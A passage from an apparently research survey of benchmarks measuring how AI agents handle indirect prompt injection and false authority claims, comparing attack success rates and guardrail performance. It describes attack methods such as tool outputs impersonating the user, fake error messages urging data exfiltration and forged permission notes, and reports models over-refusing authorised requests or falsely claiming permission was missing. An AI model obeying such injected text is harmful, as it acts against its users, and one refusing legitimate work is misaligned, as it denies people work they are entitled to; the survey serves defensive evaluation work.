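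Later benchmarks vary the pretext for the instruction in a tool's output. In *MCP Security Bench (MSB)*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) tested ten models on 2,000 attack instances. MCP, the Model Context Protocol, is a standard that Anthropic introduced in 2024 for connecting models to tools. Two of the benchmark's 12 attack types depend on false authority in a tool's response. In "user impersonation", the tool's output is written as if it came from the user, with a new and more urgent task. In "false error", the output is a fake error message with an instruction that the agent must supposedly follow for the tool to work.

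On average, user impersonation succeeded 45.7% of the time and false errors 39.2%. Rates varied widely between models, as these five show. The last column gives results for an instruction hidden in the tool's description instead of its response.

| Model | User impersonation | False error | Instruction in the tool's description |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-4o mini | 91.8% | 64.9% | 2.6% |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 65.6% | 85.3% | 18.4% |
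| Claude 4 Sonnet | 46.9% | 65.9% | 66.9% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 7.5% | 19.0% | 52.5% |
| GPT-5 | 0.3% | 1.3% | 48.9% |

GPT-5 almost never obeyed a tool result that impersonated the user, but it followed instructions in tool descriptions about half the time. The instruction hierarchy is a plausible explanation. This benchmark puts tool descriptions in the system message, so an attacker who writes one gets text into the conversation under the highest-ranking label. A model that has learned to rank text by its label would ignore the tool result and obey the description. However, the comparison is confounded because the agent had only the malicious tool for its task in the impersonation and false-error tests, but also had a benign one in the description tests.

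Zhang and colleagues did not test a tool response that gives the same instruction without a pretext, so their figures do not isolate the effect of posing as the user or of faking an error. Patel and Pai (2026), in *VATS*, tried to supply that comparison for errors. They suspected that error messages carry an implicit authority, because an agent has to act on an error to get its work done. They used an instruction to email workspace data to an outside address, placing it either in a tool's error message or in the results of successful tool calls. The models were Gemini 3.1 Pro, GPT-5.5, GLM-5.1 and Qwen3-Coder.

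The models complied in 2 of 12 trials (16.7%) when the call had succeeded and in 2 of 4 (50%) when it had failed. With so few trials, the difference could easily be chance. The test used three versions of the successful call and one error message. Qwen3-Coder accounted for both cases of compliance after a successful call but resisted the error message, while Gemini and GLM complied only when the call had failed.

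Patel and Pai then revised the error message repeatedly, keeping the variants that worked best, until every model had complied with at least one. They did not revise the successful-call versions in the same way, so this result cannot show that errors are the better channel. The only change that worked on all four models was to the instruction's position within the message. Adding official-looking markers, such as a department and a policy, mattered less here, working only on GLM and Qwen.

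GPT-5.5 flagged the instruction as suspicious in 44% of the responses in which it complied, so flagging an attack did not always prevent compliance. Yet when Patel and Pai tried the same messages on two finished products, Gemini CLI and OpenAI Codex, neither complied. These products run on Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.5, but they add instruction files and ask for approval before certain commands. They also had their own search function, so the agent could continue without the tool that had supposedly failed.

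### Permission that appears only in untrusted text

Some planted text, like the line on the web page in the PIN example, states that somebody has approved an action. Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues (2026), in *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents*, describe prompt injection in general as untrusted content that borrows the user's authority. In security terms, the agent is a "confused deputy", a program tricked into using its privileges for someone who lacks them.

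*NetInjectBench* (Shayoni, Shoaib and colleagues, 2026) contains 130 scenarios in which an agent helps run a computer network and reads tickets, alerts, logs and chat messages. Forty contain no attack, 40 contain blunt instructions to skip the approval process, and 40 contain more believable text, such as a note that a manager has approved a change or that a vendor requires it immediately. In the last ten, a change really does have approval, and the agent should make it.

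A separate record holds the real approvals and specifies the approved device, tool, change and time window. An attacker can read about this record in a ticket but cannot edit it. Shayoni and colleagues ran the 80 attack scenarios on three small models, with 7 to 8 billion parameters, and compared several ways of handling the tool calls the models proposed.

| Method | Unsafe actions in attack scenarios | Approved changes |
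| --- | --- | --- |
| Run whatever the model proposes | 82.5% | – |
| Mark the untrusted text as untrusted | 18.3% | – |
| Ask a second time without showing the untrusted text | 10.0% | – |
| Block the configuration tool entirely | 5.0% | All blocked |
| Check the approval record first | 0% | All allowed |

The fourth row shows that, without the ten approved changes, blocking the tool would look like a good defence. The perfect score in the last row is less informative than it seems, because the check reads the same record that determines which changes are legitimate. It does show the benefit of authorising actions from a trustworthy record, as Abbas and Xu recommend, but many applications have no such record for everyday requests. The models are small and old, and each scenario ends after one proposed action, so the 82.5% is a poor guide to current agents.

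### When the instruction is one the agent should follow

AgentDojo's environments contain few legitimate instructions from third parties, so a defence can score well by ignoring every instruction in a tool result. It can also score well by holding the agent to its initial plan, since only 6 of the 97 user tasks require the agent to change its plan along the way.

*AgentDyn* (Li, Wen and colleagues, 2026) removed both shortcuts. The benchmark has 60 user tasks and 28 attacker goals in three environments (shopping, GitHub and daily life), which make 560 test cases. Every user task depends on at least one helpful instruction that the agent encounters along the way. For example, a shop may require a code to complete an order, with a message that the code is in the user's inbox. An agent that treats this message only as data cannot finish the purchase.

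AgentDyn also changes where attacks appear. One AgentDojo case puts the attack in the main text of a personal website belonging to Dora, an acquaintance of the user. Li and colleagues object that Dora would not attack visitors to her own site, and that a defence cannot tell whether text there expresses her wishes. They instead put the attack in an advertisement, which an outsider could realistically buy.

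The effect on defences was severe. These are the results with GPT-4o as the agent:

| Defence | User tasks completed without an attack | Attack success rate |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None | 53.3% | 37.8% |
| ProtectAI (a classifier that screens tool results) | 0% | 0.9% |
| PromptGuard2 (another such classifier) | 60.0% | 27.2% |
| Tool Filter (chooses the permitted tools in advance) | 8.3% | 4.2% |
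| CaMeL (turns the request into a fixed program) | 0% | 0% |

Tool Filter seemed to offer a good tradeoff in AgentDojo, where it cut attack success against GPT-4o to 7.5%, but in AgentDyn it blocked tools that were needed later. PromptGuard2 let most ordinary work through, but it discarded the whole tool result when it detected an attack, and the share of user tasks completed under attack fell to 20.8%.

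Agents kept stopping to ask the user for confirmation, so Li and colleagues told them to finish every task without asking. This raises the completion rate but removes a precaution that might have stopped some attacks. CaMeL relies on security policies written for each environment, so its two zeros may partly reflect a lack of such policies. *AutoDojo* (2026) leaves CaMeL out of its tests on AgentDyn because writing the policies would take so much work.

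An evaluator who includes helpful instructions needs a standard for telling them from attacks, and *When Tool Outputs Become Commands* (2026) proposes one. Suppose a user asks an agent to find the quarterly report and send it to Alice. The agent cannot know the file's location until a search returns it, so it must let a tool result shape its next action. That result only fills in a detail of what the user authorised. If it also contains a request to send a copy to someone else, it tries to add a recipient whom the user never authorised. For a tool call c, the definition is:

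Violation(c) = Execute(c) ∧ ¬Permitted(c)

A violation occurs when a tool call runs without authorization from the user's request or the legitimate steps that followed from it, whether or not a tool result suggested the call. The hard part is deciding what is permitted, especially when the request is vague. In one AgentDyn scenario, for example, the user asks the agent to follow whatever instructions John has emailed about a GitHub repository. *AutoDojo* classes 12 of the 60 user tasks as leaving the action itself open, and in those tasks a legitimate instruction and an attack can look very similar.

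### Fixed and adaptive attacks

A benchmark score always depends on the attack text as well as the model. Let Sᵢ(a) be 1 if text a succeeds in test case i and 0 if it fails. A test with one fixed text, a₀, in all n cases reports

(1/n) Σᵢ Sᵢ(a₀)

An attacker who can try every text in a set A, and needs only one of them to work in each case, achieves

(1/n) Σᵢ maxₐ∈A Sᵢ(a)

If A includes a₀, the second figure cannot be lower than the first. A fixed test therefore gives a lower limit on what an attacker could achieve, but no upper limit. Choosing the best of four wordings for each AgentDojo case raised the success rate against GPT-4o by about ten points, to 57.6%. A real adaptive attacker does better than choosing from a list, because they can learn from each failed attempt.

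AgentDojo is not meant to be a fixed test. Invariant Labs, which helped to build it, explains that the suite has no fixed injections, so that researchers can add new attacks as defences change. Debenedetti and colleagues warn that it is very easy to build a defence that stops any one attack. For instance, repeating the user's request after each tool call cut the standard attack's success rate to 27.8%, but they do not expect this defence to hold against an attacker who knows about it.

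Many papers still use the standard attack text, which has been public since 2024. Li and colleagues think developers have probably trained newer models, including the GPT-5 and Claude 4 families, on similar text. If so, a low score may mean that a model recognises a familiar message, which is useful but much narrower than resisting injection. To check, they wrote new attacks by hand to suit AgentDyn's scenarios.

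| Model | Standard text | Attacks written for the scenario |
| --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-5 mini | 0.4% | 2.1% |
| GPT-5.1 | 5.0% | 5.6% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.9% | 3.0% |

The new attacks succeeded more often against all three models, several times more often in two cases, but their success rates stayed low. This is some evidence that the newer models' resistance extends beyond the familiar wording. However, weak attacks would also produce low rates, and Li and colleagues conclude that research on attacks has fallen behind research on defences. Developers' own tests and public contests such as the Indirect Prompt Injection Arena are more demanding.

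### The latest published scores

AI companies now publish injection results in system cards, the documents that accompany a new model. The most informative cards include the number of attempts the attacker had.

| Model and card | Test | Attempts | Attack success rate |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Claude Opus 4.6, February 2026 | Coding, no added safeguards | 200 | 0% |
| Claude Opus 4.6, February 2026 | Graphical interface, no added safeguards | 1 | 17.8% |
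| Claude Opus 4.6, February 2026 | Graphical interface, no added safeguards | 200 | 78.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.6, February 2026 | Graphical interface, with safeguards | 200 | 57.1% |
| Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5, June 2026 | Coding, adaptive attacks | 200 per scenario | 0.41% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, August 2026 update | OpenAI's indirect injection tests | Rate per attempt | 3.77% |

According to figures VentureBeat took from Anthropic's system card, Opus 4.6 withstood 200 attempts as a coding agent, but when it operated a graphical interface, the attack success rate was 17.8% for a single attempt and 78.6% within 200. If each attempt had had an independent 17.8% chance, at least one of 200 would almost certainly have succeeded, so the 78.6% rate suggests that some scenarios were far harder to break than others.

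Digital Applied (2026), a consultancy, reports an attack success rate of 0.41% for Anthropic's June models and 2.09% for their predecessor, Opus 4.8. As in Guo and colleagues' test with paid attackers, it matters whether the rate counts whole scenarios or single attempts. If 0.41% of single attempts succeeded, and attempts were independent, an attacker who made 200 attempts would have a 56% chance of succeeding at least once. Anthropic reports that Mythos 5 had the best result yet on an injection benchmark from the security company Gray Swan.

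TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* gives separate figures for indirect attacks, which arrive through tools, and direct attacks, in which the user tries to override higher-ranking instructions. Direct attacks generated by GPT-Red, OpenAI's automated attacker, succeeded against GPT-5.6 Sol about 0.05% of the time. Indirect attacks succeeded 3.77% of the time against Sol, 3.32% against GPT-5.6 Terra and 2.94% against GPT-5.6 Luna. These models are no longer OpenAI's newest, since the company published the *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) in September.

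The 0.05% figure does not measure resistance to false authority claims in general, because such claims don't always conflict with a higher-ranking instruction. According to *Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1*, a review of the system card for the models that followed Mythos 5, robustness to indirect injection improved again, but Mythos 5.1's relative weaknesses in behavioural tests included accepting authorisation claims it could not verify.

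## Paired tests in which the claimed permission is sometimes real

Suppose an employee asks an office agent to email a client's contact list to someone and adds, "My manager approved this." The message is ordinary work if the manager did approve it, but contains a false authority claim if not. The words are the same in both cases, so nobody can label the item correctly just by reading it.

The matched prompts in persuasion research avoid this problem because no one in them can actually grant permission. For the same reason, they cannot be used to measure false alarms.

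Some requests are harmful whoever approves them, so their label depends only on the request. Even so, Hu (2026) found in *Silence Is Endorsement* that adding unsupported authorisation claims to harmful items from two safety datasets, WildGuard and ATBench, raised approval by model-based monitors. The labelling problem arises with requests that permission can make legitimate, such as a refund or a file transfer.

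Zhao and Lin (2026), in *DeputyBench*, state the problem formally. Whether an action is authorised depends on four things:

A(a, r, W, P) ∈ {0, 1}

Here a is the action, r is the request and conversation, W is the state of the world, and P is the organisation's rules. A test item that contains only r leaves out W and P, so it may have no correct label.

A paired test includes each item twice. The request stays the same, but one fact in W changes, so that A is 1 in one version and 0 in the other. A model passes the pair only if it acts in the authorised version and refuses in the unauthorised one.

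The model also needs a way to learn the fact that changed. Otherwise it gets identical input for both versions and can only guess. If it acts with probability p each time, it passes the pair with probability p(1 − p), which is at most 25%. A classifier that always gives the same answer to the same text passes no pairs. Zhao and Lin confirmed this with a simple text classifier, which got 50% of individual versions right and 0% of pairs.

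### Why refusing everything fails

Take ten pairs, which make 20 items. The permission is real in ten of them and missing in the other ten.

| Model's behaviour | Unauthorised requests refused | Authorised requests carried out | Items correct | Pairs passed |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Refuses everything | 10 of 10 | 0 of 10 | 10 of 20 | 0 of 10 |
| Does everything | 0 of 10 | 10 of 10 | 10 of 20 | 0 of 10 |
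| Distinguishes them imperfectly | 9 of 10 | 6 of 10 | 15 of 20 | 5 or 6 of 10 |

A test with only the unauthorised items would give the model that refuses everything a perfect score. It fails every pair.

In general, let U be the share of authorised requests the model carries out and S the share of unauthorised requests it refuses. Let X be the share of pairs it gets exactly backwards, acting only when it should refuse. The share of pairs passed is then

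J = U + S − 1 + X

If S is 100%, X must be zero and J equals U. A model that refuses every unauthorised request can therefore pass more pairs only by carrying out more of the authorised requests.

AgentDojo measures how often agents complete the user's task and how often attacks succeed. Good results on both would not show that an agent can tell a real permission from a false one, because it can finish the task without making that distinction.

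### SudoBench

*SudoBench* (Siu, Shi and colleagues, 2026) contains 135 pairs of tests, in three families of 45, set in a fictional consulting firm with six staff. The two versions in each pair differ in one fact supplied by the runtime, the software that runs the agent and passes messages to it.

| Family | What both versions share | What changes |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Confused deputy | A verified user makes a request | Whether this user has permission for it |
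| Source label | A document asks the agent to act | Whether the author is a verified colleague or an unverified outsider |
| Scope check | A verified colleague's document asks the agent to act | Whether the session's permissions cover the action |

In one source-label pair, the user asks the agent to read a memo and complete its action items. The memo, headed as coming from the office of the Head of Strategy, contains a request to send a client's contact list to a senior manager at the firm. Above the memo, the runtime adds a note stating who wrote it and whether the runtime has verified that person. The agent should send the list in the version where the author is the Head of Strategy, and refuse in the version where the author is an unverified person at the client company. The memo's wording is the same in both versions, so its heading is a true authority claim in the first and a false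 one in the second.

Many real agents never receive such a note. Siu and colleagues examined OpenClaw and three related open-source runtimes, and none gave the model a stable identifier for the user or a list of the user's permissions.

They tested ten models with and without this information in April and May 2026. The table shows what the models did, as a percentage of pairs.

| Information given to the model | Passed | Did neither action | Did both | Did only the unauthorised one |
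| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 5.8 | 34.4 | 55.2 | 4.7 |
| Source labels | 20.1 | 34.3 | 43.0 | 2.5 |
| Session permissions | 45.9 | 37.4 | 15.1 | 1.6 |
| Both | 49.3 | 36.2 | 13.6 | 0.9 |

In the first row, the two inputs in each pair are identical, so a model can only guess. It should get both cases right about as often as it gets both wrong, and the two rates were close.

With both kinds of information, the models refused 85.6% of unauthorised requests, up from 40.1%. But they completed 62.9% of authorised requests, hardly more than the 61.0% without it. In over a third of pairs they completed neither request, and a test of unauthorised requests alone would count all of those pairs as successes.

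Each kind of information helped most on the tests whose correct answer depended on it. Source labels raised the pass rate in the source-label family from 6.2% to 49.6%. The list of permissions raised the pass rate from 4.9% to 51.8% for confused deputies and from 6.2% to 50.2% for scope checks.

The models failed in quite different ways. These are the results with both kinds of information, again as a percentage of pairs:

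| Model | Passed | Did both actions | Failed the authorised request |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 64.4 | 6.7 | 28.9 |
| Qwen 3.6 Plus | 59.3 | 6.7 | 34.1 |
| GLM 5.1 | 59.3 | 1.5 | 39.3 |
| MiMo v2.5 Pro | 57.0 | 0.7 | 42.2 |
| Kimi K2.6 | 56.3 | 0.7 | 43.0 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 52.6 | 7.4 | 40.0 |
| MiniMax M2.7 | 47.4 | 25.9 | 26.7 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 46.7 | 24.4 | 28.9 |
| GPT-5.4 | 33.3 | 0 | 66.7 |
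| Grok 4.20 | 17.0 | 61.5 | 21.5 |

GPT-5.4 was one of four models that refused at least 98% of unauthorised requests, so it would rank near the top on those items alone. It ranks second to last on pairs because it failed two-thirds of the authorised requests. Grok 4.20 completed more authorised requests than any other model but refused only 32% of the unauthorised ones.

A runtime that blocked every unauthorised tool call would raise the average pass rate to 62.9% but no higher, because it cannot make a call that the model never attempts. Even that figure is optimistic for source-label pairs, because the runtime would have to identify which piece of text caused each call.

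Some failures on authorised requests had causes other than a mistaken judgment about permission. Siu and colleagues used a language model to classify 500 failures on these requests. Of these, 22% involved an objection that the data was sensitive, for instance because it came from HR, and 12% involved a false statement that permission was missing. The rest were unclear or had other causes, such as confusion about the task. Some runs reached the five-turn limit, and excluding them would make the completion rate for authorised requests 66.7%.

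A smaller test put false authority claims into the documents. Each document contained either an imitation of the runtime's note about the author or a false statement that the session now had the missing permission, while the genuine information remained in place. The models acted on the false text in 25 of 300 runs. Six of the ten models never did, but DeepSeek V3.2 acted on 9 of 15 false permissions, even though its system prompt included a rule that documents could not change permissions. The forgeries were simple. Each model faced 15 of each kind, so a score of zero on one kind is compatible with a true rate as high as 18%.

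### Who decides the right answer

A single author set SudoBench's expected outcomes, and nobody else labelled the pairs independently. The team rewrote or discarded any pair whose answer a charitable reader could dispute. This makes the remaining labels more reliable, but it also removes the ambiguous requests, where an agent most needs good judgment.

Siu and colleagues point out that one misjudged pair can change a model's result in a family by only 1/45, or about two percentage points. That holds for isolated mistakes, but a disagreement about the rules could affect a whole family at once. SudoBench assumes that a verified colleague may give the agent tasks. In a firm where only the user may do so, the agent should refuse both versions of all 45 source-label pairs, but it would score zero for doing so.

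Refusing in the memo example is also somewhat debatable, because the senior manager who would receive the contact list already has access to that client's files. Sending it would reveal nothing new to her, so refusal is correct only because of who made the request.

A model may also be able to use the format of the source labels as a shortcut. Labels for trusted authors are plain email addresses, while those for untrusted authors often include a name or a remark that the origin is unverified. The main pattern did recur in a second group of 45 pairs set in a hospital, where the most relevant information raised pass rates to between 39% and 64%, depending on the family.

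Jing, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Same Operation, Different Permission*, instead used three annotators with security experience. They placed each of 50 operations in two contexts where it was permitted and two where it was forbidden. For example, an employee may issue a refund while a delegation is active but not after someone has revoked it. The annotators labelled all 200 contexts independently and agreed on 186. After discussing the other 14, they overturned the majority's label in three.

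If SudoBench's 270 versions were equally contentious, about 19 would be open to dispute. The real number may be lower, since most of SudoBench's answers depend only on whether a permission is on a list.

### When a guardrail blocks for the wrong reason

Jing and colleagues used 160 of these contexts, half lawful and half forbidden, to test guardrails that review an operation before it runs. Two of the eight setups classified every case correctly. Qwen3Guard, which screens for harmful content, allowed all 80 lawful operations and 72 of the 80 forbidden ones. This is unsurprising because the text of a refund request is harmless whether or not anyone authorised it.

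A guardrail can block a forbidden operation without having judged it correctly. In one run, Qwen3.5-9B, a small model, had to give its verdicts in a structured format. None of the 80 forbidden operations ran, but the model had rejected only 22 of them. Its answers for the other 58 were unusable, so the system blocked those operations by default. The same fault blocked most lawful operations, and only 10 of 80 ran. When the researchers forced the output into the right format, 71 lawful operations ran and still no forbidden ones did.

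Adding a second guardrail can also block many lawful requests. On another 1,215 requests, taken from public examples of access policies, Qwen3.5-27B wrongly approved only one. Requiring approval from a second model, GPT-OSS Safeguard, removed that error but rejected 171 lawful requests that Qwen had allowed.

### Newer models and company records

In SudoBench the deciding fact is in the prompt or attached to a document, whereas in DeputyBench the agent must find it in company records using ordinary business tools. Zhao and Lin tested 11 model configurations on 100 pairs in October and November 2026. In 17 of the pairs, a caller or relative claims authority over another customer's account.

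| Model | All pairs passed | Customer-account claims | All pairs, ignoring unauthorised reads |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 59.8% | 51.0% | 64.8% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 59.3% | 64.7% | 92.7% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 27.3% | 28.7% | 57.6% |

The last column matters because DeputyBench also counts opening a protected record without permission as a violation. An agent that opens a customer's bank details, finds that the payment lacks approval and correctly refuses to pay still fails the pair. Gemini 4 Neon never carried out a prohibited action such as a payment or disclosure, but it read protected records in about a third of the unauthorised versions. GPT-6.2 Astra read them much less often, but it refused or put off 31.8% of legitimate requests.

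Whether an early read should count as a failure depends on the organisation. Counting it as one is reasonable for medical or financial records, but it means the headline scores are not directly comparable with SudoBench's.

The 100 tasks are also harder than a neutral selection would be, because Zhao and Lin chose them partly based on how models performed. Near the end, they replaced five of the easiest tasks with five that no model had passed, which lowered the two leading scores by four to five points.

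They therefore wrote a separate set of 24 tasks and fixed it before running any model. Half of these tasks had no restrictions on reading, and all four models tested passed every pair. On the other half, Astra passed 86.1%, Opus 66.7% and Neon 58.3%. A short checklist naming the conditions to confirm, but not whether they held, raised all three to 100%. These results are encouraging but not conclusive, because there were so few tasks. They suggest that current models can distinguish real permission from false when a trustworthy record exists and they consult it first.

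### When permission stays the same and the source changes

Paired tests can also keep the permission fixed and change something that should not matter. Ahad, Hossain and colleagues (2026) did this in *Influence Is Not Authority*, testing guardrails that check which text caused a tool call. These guardrails are based on the idea that if a web page, rather than the user, caused the agent to make a payment, the page probably contained an indirect prompt injection.

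One such guardrail removes the user's request from the context and measures how much support for the tool call falls. It then does the same with the tool result. The score is the difference between the two:

m = support from the user − support from the tool result

A low score looks like an attack.

Suppose a user asks an agent to send money to Alice and includes her account number. Both the request and the number come from the user, so the score is high. If the user leaves the number out, the agent has to look it up with a banking tool. The transfer and the permission are the same, but part of the support for the transfer now comes from the tool. In a real attack, the tool result would redirect the money to someone else.

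Ahad and colleagues built 24 cases like this, covering payments, email, calendars and Slack. They calculated the score with two different models.

| Average change | Llama | Gemma |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Support from the user, after moving the value to the tool | −0.43 | −0.53 |
| Support from the tool, after moving the value to the tool | +0.75 | +0.48 |
| Score m, after moving the value to the tool | −1.18 | −1.01 |
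| Score m, authorised action compared with an unauthorised one | −0.53 | −0.46 |

For Llama, the first two rows give −0.43 − 0.75 = −1.18. The score fell in all 24 cases with both models. On average, looking up Alice's account number raised suspicion of the transfer about twice as much as sending the money to the wrong person did. The lookup, which was harmless, had the larger effect in 23 of the 24 cases with Llama but only 14 with Gemma.

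Unauthorised actions scored lower on average, so the score does contain some information about attacks. The difficulty is setting the threshold. A threshold that flags none of the authorised actions catches only 25% of the unauthorised ones with Llama and 37.5% with Gemma.

Guardrails with more elaborate methods also had trouble. AgentWatcher finds the influential text and applies written rules to it. When the outside text agreed with the user, it flagged 21 of 24 unauthorised actions and 4 of 24 authorised ones. When the text contradicted the user, it flagged all 48 actions, including those where the agent was still doing what the user had asked. Some caution is sensible there because the context does contain a conflicting instruction, but flagging every action does not distinguish authorised actions from unauthorised ones.

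AttriGuard checks whether the agent would make the same call if the outside text had less influence. It blocked 47.1% of authorised actions and 36.3% of unauthorised ones, a difference that could be due to chance.

These are constructed cases, and the researchers supplied the unauthorised actions themselves instead of waiting for an agent to choose them. They also rebuilt the scoring method from a published description of a guardrail called CausalArmor, because its code was not available. The results therefore show a weakness in this kind of signal, but not how often it would cause problems in practice.

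A guardrail that judges permission poorly can still stop attacks. Ahad and colleagues ran AttriGuard with a live agent on 14 tasks containing a conflicting instruction, and it cut the rate of the unauthorised outcome from 24.3% to 2.9%. In 12 of the 13 runs where AttriGuard blocked an unauthorised action, the agent then did what the user wanted. But in all nine runs where it blocked an authorised action, the user didn't get the result they had asked for.

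## How items are selected from existing benchmarks

Writing new test cases, as Siu and colleagues did for SudoBench, takes a lot of work, and there are no earlier results to compare with. Researchers can instead select items from a benchmark that other teams already use. A guardrail's score then depends partly on which items the researchers found and which they left out. No standard subset of authority claims or tool injections appears to exist, so each team sets its own selection rule.

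A full selection has nine steps, though few studies need all of them:

1. Write an inclusion rule before seeing any results.
2. Apply the rule to the labels and other data that the source benchmark already contains.
3. Where those are not enough, search the text for keywords.
4. Use a language model to label items that the keywords would miss.
5. Check the candidates by hand, along with a sample of the rejected items.
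6. Drop invalid items and record the reason.
7. Remove duplicates and near-duplicates.
8. Add matched controls, so that the subset can reveal false alarms.
9. Publish the identifier of every selected item.

The inclusion rule has to settle borderline cases. For example, a rule for authority claims must specify whether to include a patient who reports a doctor's advice, a famous character in a role-play, or a web page stating that the user has given approval. If a team decides these cases after seeing the results, it may unintentionally keep the items that support its conclusion.

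### A source with the wrong attack

A benchmark for agents may contain no tool injections. *AgentHarm* (Andriushchenko, Souly and colleagues, 2025) has 110 harmful tasks, ten in each of 11 categories such as fraud and harassment. The tasks involve 104 simulated tools, so a keyword search for "email" or "web page" would probably match many of them, but the harmful instruction comes from the user. Andriushchenko and colleagues contrast this with AgentDojo, where the harm comes from text planted in a tool's output.

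AgentHarm puts its harmful instructions in the user's message, so it would give misleading scores if used to test defences against tool injection. A model that refuses harmful requests from users would score well even if it followed every instruction planted in a web page, and a classifier that screens only tool results would score badly.

AgentHarm is a better source of items for testing authority claims. A researcher could add a false claim to each request and measure how much compliance rises. However, the tasks are explicitly malicious, so no real permission would make them legitimate, and they cannot supply the authorised half of a paired test.

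### Rules that use the benchmark's own data

AgentDojo includes reference tool calls for both the user tasks and the attacker's goals. Li, Cao and Xiao (2026), in *ToolFence*, used those calls to separate AgentDojo's 629 cases into attacks that need an extra tool and attacks that misuse a tool the agent needs anyway. A guardrail that only restricts the choice of tools can stop an agent from sending an email when the user asked for a summary, but not from paying the wrong account when the user asked for a payment. The ToolFence guardrail checks both the tool and its arguments before each call.

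Their rule has three outcomes:

- A case is cross-tool if the attack needs at least one tool that the user's task does not.
- It is same-tool if the attack needs only the user's tools but changes a sensitive argument, such as the recipient or the file path.
- It is ambiguous if the attack has no comparable tool call.

An attack that does both counts as cross-tool.

| Environment | Cross-tool | Same-tool | Ambiguous | Total |
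| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Workspace | 222 | 18 | 0 | 240 |
| Slack | 86 | 19 | 0 | 105 |
| Travel | 114 | 6 | 20 | 140 |
| Banking | 102 | 42 | 0 | 144 |
| Total | 524 | 85 | 20 | 629 |

A program can apply this rule without anyone reading the attack text, so another team should get the same counts. Li and colleagues also kept the 20 ambiguous cases as a separate group.

The division matters because same-tool attacks make up only 13.5% of the benchmark. A guardrail that stopped every other attack but let through half of the same-tool attacks would have an overall attack success rate under 7%. That low rate would hide the guardrail's failure in half the cases where the attacker only needs to change an argument. In the ToolFence tests, the Tool Filter defence was noticeably more vulnerable to same-tool attacks than to cross-tool ones.

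Still, the two groups also differ in their mix of environments. Banking supplies 49% of the same-tool cases but only 19% of the cross-tool cases, so a gap between the groups may partly reflect a gap between Banking and the other environments. Comparing the groups within each environment would avoid this problem, although Travel has only six same-tool cases.

A similar division would not work for authority claims, because in AgentDojo the claim is part of the attack wording, and researchers can put any wording into any case. Li and colleagues tested six wordings, one of which imitates a system message, and averaged all six in their main results. Attacks on an undefended Qwen3-max succeeded 21.2% of the time on average, but readers can't tell from that figure how well the imitation system message worked. To study authority claims, researchers would have to select by wording and report results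 for each wording separately.

### Matching attacks to scenarios

Some benchmarks combine attacks and scenarios automatically, but not every combination makes sense. *BLINDSPOT* (Asif, Mohammadi Amiri and colleagues, 2026) has 22 attack families and 35 scenarios, in which an agent uses tools over an average of 14.7 turns. One family reuses an expired approval, which is possible only if the scenario has approvals that can expire. An attack through planted text requires a scenario with outside content that the attacker can influence.

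BLINDSPOT checks each scenario for the tools, policies and other conditions that an attack needs. If s is a scenario and a is an attack family, the set of valid combinations is

C = {(s, a) : a ∈ Applicable(s)}

Without this rule, there would be 770 combinations, some of them impossible. An agent would get credit for resisting attacks that could never have worked, so the measured attack success rate would be too low.

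Asif and colleagues also tag each family with the mechanisms it uses. Eight families have the authority spoofing tag and nine have the indirect injection tag. A family can have several tags, so the number with at least one of these two could be anywhere from 9 to 17.

Selecting by tag would also be unreliable, because the tags belong to families, not to individual conversations. Conversations within a family can differ because a language model plays the attacker and writes each message in response to what the agent has just done. For example, the configuration for the "compliance drift" family lists its mechanism as incremental reframing, but the attacker's instructions suggest claiming prior approval, among other kinds of pressure. Only some conversations in that family may therefore contain an authority claim. A researcher who wanted every authority claim in BLINDSPOT would have to label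 each conversation.

The collection also seems unsuitable for estimating how often agents fail. It contains more than 2,500 conversations, over 500 in each of five outcome categories. One category is for conversations that a technical failure left unresolved. These make up 2–5% of each model's results but apparently about a fifth of the collection, which suggests that the team balanced it by outcome. This balance is useful for testing a judge, but the number of unsafe conversations in a subset of the collection would mostly reflect the balancing.

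### When the labels describe something else

Many safety datasets label prompts by the content requested, not by how the request is made. For example, *A Dual-Hypothesis Reasoning Framework for LLM Guardrails* (Islam, Alam and Surdeanu, 2026) reports results on WildGuardMix, a dataset for training and testing guardrails, across 14 categories, including cyberattacks, copyright violations and hate speech. A false claim to be an administrator could appear in almost any of these categories, so they don't help find authority claims.

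Islam and colleagues also use an extended version in which annotations mark the words that make an unsafe prompt unsafe. These annotations are closer to what a search for authority claims needs, but in a prompt that combines a harmful request with a false credential, they might mark only the request.

WildJailbreak looks more promising because it focuses on jailbreaks. It came out of WildTeaming, a project that studied jailbreaks written by real users. Although the dataset is built around tactics, its prompts may not all have reliable tactic labels. Anyone selecting from it would first have to check whether such labels exist and whether "authority" means the same thing there as in their own rule.

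If a source has no relevant labels, researchers can construct them. Almheiri, Kongrat and colleagues (2025), in *Role-Aware Language Models for Secure and Contextualized Access Control in Organizations*, started with Dolly-15k, a collection of ordinary instructions with no information about permissions. They grouped the instructions by meaning and assigned the groups to roles in an invented organisation with 20 positions. Some instructions became available to everyone and others only to particular roles, such as the chief executive.

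Each of their test sets has 500 permitted requests and 500 forbidden ones. Of the forbidden requests, 300 come from someone in the wrong role, 100 from a role outside the organisation and 100 from a role with a garbled name. Because of this mix, a model that wrongly granted 30% of the wrong-role requests and none of the others would have an overall error rate of only 18% on forbidden requests.

The labels are consistent but somewhat arbitrary, since an instruction is reserved for the chief executive only because of the group it landed in. In the main tests, the evaluation script states the user's role, so the items measure whether a model applies the role it receives, not how it handles false authority claims. To test such claims, Almheiri and colleagues would need separate evidence of who the user is, so that the stated role could be true in some items and false in others.

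### Keyword search and the claims it misses

When labels don't help, the easiest method is to search for words such as "administrator", "authorised" or "approved". Precision and recall measure how well a search works. Precision is the share of flagged items that belong in the subset, and recall is the share of items belonging in the subset that the search flagged.

The following example is invented. A source benchmark has 2,000 prompts, of which 120 contain an authority claim. A keyword search flags 150 prompts.

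| | Authority claim | No authority claim | Total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
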